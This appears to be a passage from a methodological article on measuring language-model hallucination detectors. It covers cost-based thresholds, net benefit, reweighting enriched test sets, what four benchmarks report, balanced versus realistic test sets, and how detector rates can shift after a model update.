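Requiring half of all alarms to be right is somewhat arbitrary, since the right balance depends on what each mistake costs. If a missed hallucination costs M and a false alarm costs F, the expected cost per answer is:

b·(1 − TPR)·M + (1 − b)·FPR·F

On 1,000 answers with a 5% base rate, the detector that flags 80% of hallucinated answers and 20% of clean ones misses 10 hallucinations and raises 190 false alarms. If M is the loss from a miss and F the loss from a false alarm, the total loss is 10M + 190F with this detector, 50M with no detector, and 950F if every answer is flagged. So even though 83% of its alarms are false, the detector is better than none if M is more than 4.75 times F, and better than flagging everything if M is less than 76 times F.

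The team calculates this cost on the validation set for each threshold and chooses the threshold with the lowest cost. If the detector's outputs are accurate probabilities for the base rate in use, the best rule is to flag an answer when its probability of being a hallucination exceeds F/(F + M), where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. When a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, that threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

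Medical researchers use a related score called net benefit to assess diagnostic tests:

net benefit = b·TPR − (1 − b)·FPR·F/M

With the same detector and a cost ratio of ten, the net benefit is 0.040 − 0.019, or 0.021. A detector that catches 21 hallucinated answers per 1,000 answers and raises no false alarms would have the same net benefit. Using no detector has a net benefit of zero.

The costs are usually guesses. A company may know what a reviewer's time costs but not what a wrong legal answer costs. Reporting the result for several cost ratios is more honest than picking one.

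### Reweighting an enriched test set

The calculations above correct for the class shares in the test set. If an enriched set also contains the wrong mix of answers within each class, the team has to weight each answer by one divided by its chance of selection.

In the earlier example, a team labelled 500 answers that a screening model found suspicious and 500 others, and weighting cut the false-positive rate from 10.1% to 3.3%. It changes recall too:

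| Group | Weight | Hallucinated answers labelled | Caught by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 2 | 300 | 270 |
| Others | 18 | 10 | 4 |

The detector caught 274 of 310 hallucinated answers (88%) when each answer counted equally, and 612 of 780 (78%) when the answers were weighted. The unweighted figure is too high because the screening model and the detector tend to detect the same errors, and the labelled set contains too many of those errors.

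The weighted figure is less precise. Catching one more of the ten hallucinated answers in the second group would raise the estimated recall by 2.3 percentage points, while catching one more in the suspicious group would raise it by only 0.3 points. Those ten answers account for more than 90% of the estimate's variance. The standard error is about 4.7 points, twice what 310 equally weighted answers would give, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 69% to 88%. Even this interval is too narrow, because a normal approximation is unreliable with only ten answers in the second group.

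Labelling another 1,000 answers from the second group would cut the standard error to about three points, but another 1,000 suspicious hallucinated answers would hardly reduce it.

### Why not remove hallucinated answers instead

A simpler approach is to delete hallucinated answers at random until the test set matches the target base rate. A team that has 500 answers of each kind and is aiming for 5% would keep all the clean answers but only 26 hallucinated ones. The standard error of an 80% recall estimate would rise from 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points, and the estimate of the false-positive rate would be no more precise.

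Abbasi and colleagues tried both methods. When they subsampled attacks to a 2% rate, the confidence interval for one detector was 2.46 times as wide as with weighting. Averaging over many random subsamples would recover some of the lost precision, but the formulas use every answer in a single calculation.

### What current benchmarks report

None of four prominent benchmarks makes precision at a chosen base rate its main result, and they differ in how easily a reader can calculate it:

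| Benchmark | Scores for detectors | What a reader can calculate for whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHalDet | AUROC | No precision, because there is no threshold |
| TRIVIA+ | Precision, recall, F1, accuracy, AUROC, area under the precision-recall curve | Both rates, and so precision at any base rate |
| SHAM-Bench | F1, precision and recall for words and sentences | Usually neither rate |
| FaithBench | Balanced accuracy and macro F1 | Both rates, with some algebra and the prevalence |

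Li and colleagues give every detector in OpenHalDet the same generated answers and labels, so the comparison is fair. They split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, with the same share of hallucinated answers in each part. Thresholds could be set on the validation part, so recall at a fixed false-positive rate would be easy to add. They mention the false-positive rate at 95% recall as one of their metrics, but report only AUROC in their results tables.

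Li and colleagues also appear to choose the direction of each detector's score on the test set. If a high score goes with correct answers, they reverse it, so no AUROC in their tables is below 0.50. This matters little for a test set with 2,000 answers, but HumanEval has only 33, and the AUROC values imply that 10 are in one class and 23 in the other. A random scorer would average about 0.59 there after the reversal. They publish confidence intervals for some detectors, and one on HumanEval runs from 0.30 to 0.77. They say that the benchmark does not certify detectors for high-stakes use.

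Huang and Lane leave AUROC out of SHAM-Bench because several of their detectors mark words without giving scores. That is a good reason, but they could still report a false-positive rate, which requires only a count of the clean answers in which a detector marked anything. The benchmark's standard deviations measure how much performance varies across its six tasks, not the uncertainty from having a limited number of answers.

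According to Huang and Lane, FaithBench reports balanced accuracy and macro F1. Balanced accuracy alone is not enough to predict a detector's precision at a given base rate. A balanced accuracy of 0.80 could mean a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 35%, or a TPR of 65% and an FPR of 5%. At a 5% base rate, the first detector's precision would be 12.5% and the second's 41%. If the two rates were published, readers would not have to work them out.

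### When a balanced test set is better

A team that only wants to know which of two detectors is better should usually test them on equal numbers of hallucinated and clean answers, even if hallucinations are rare in use. Suppose one detector catches 80% of hallucinated answers and the other 70%, and they disagree on 20% of the hallucinated answers. In a random sample of 1,000 answers with a 5% base rate, only 50 are hallucinated, and the difference in recall has a standard error of 6.2 points. In a balanced set of the same size, 500 are hallucinated, and the standard error falls to 1.9 points. The balanced set has 500 clean answers instead of 950, but this increases the standard error of the difference in false-positive rates by only about 40%.

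Balanced sets also make papers easier to compare, because accuracy and average precision have the same chance level on all of them. This is a strong reason to keep balanced sets, but not to rank detectors by their F1 or accuracy on them, which amounts to assuming a 50% base rate. The team should instead use the balanced set to compare detectors by recall at the false-positive rate it can tolerate, or by expected cost at its own base rate.

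### When the errors change too

All of these adjustments assume that the detector's two rates will be the same in use as in the test, at least within each group of answers. This assumption may fail for a new language model if it makes fewer errors and those errors are harder to detect.

TRIVIA+ gives some evidence that detection rates depend on the type of error. SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini caught 87% of answers that contradicted the source but only 59% of those that added something the source did not mention. The second figure comes from 27 answers, and the other five detectors showed no significant difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Huang and Lane also warn that the older systems that wrote Zhou's summaries made very different errors from those today's models make.

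Suppose a detector has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 4.2%, and an update to the language model halves the base rate from 10% to 5%. If the TPR stayed at 80%, the number of missed hallucinations per 1,000 answers would fall from 20 to 10. But if the remaining hallucinations are subtler and the TPR drops to 50%, the detector will miss 25, more than before the update, and its precision will be 38% instead of 50%.

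Counting alarms would not reveal the problem. The detector would flag 65 answers per 1,000, and the team would estimate a base rate of 3% using the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old rates. They would conclude that the new model was even better than it is.

False-positive rates can also change. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools agents used, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% at the same threshold, although its AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.79.

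The only reliable check is to label a fresh random sample of answers after each major change to the language model, its instructions or its users. The sample has to include answers that the detector passed, because the hallucinations it missed are among them.
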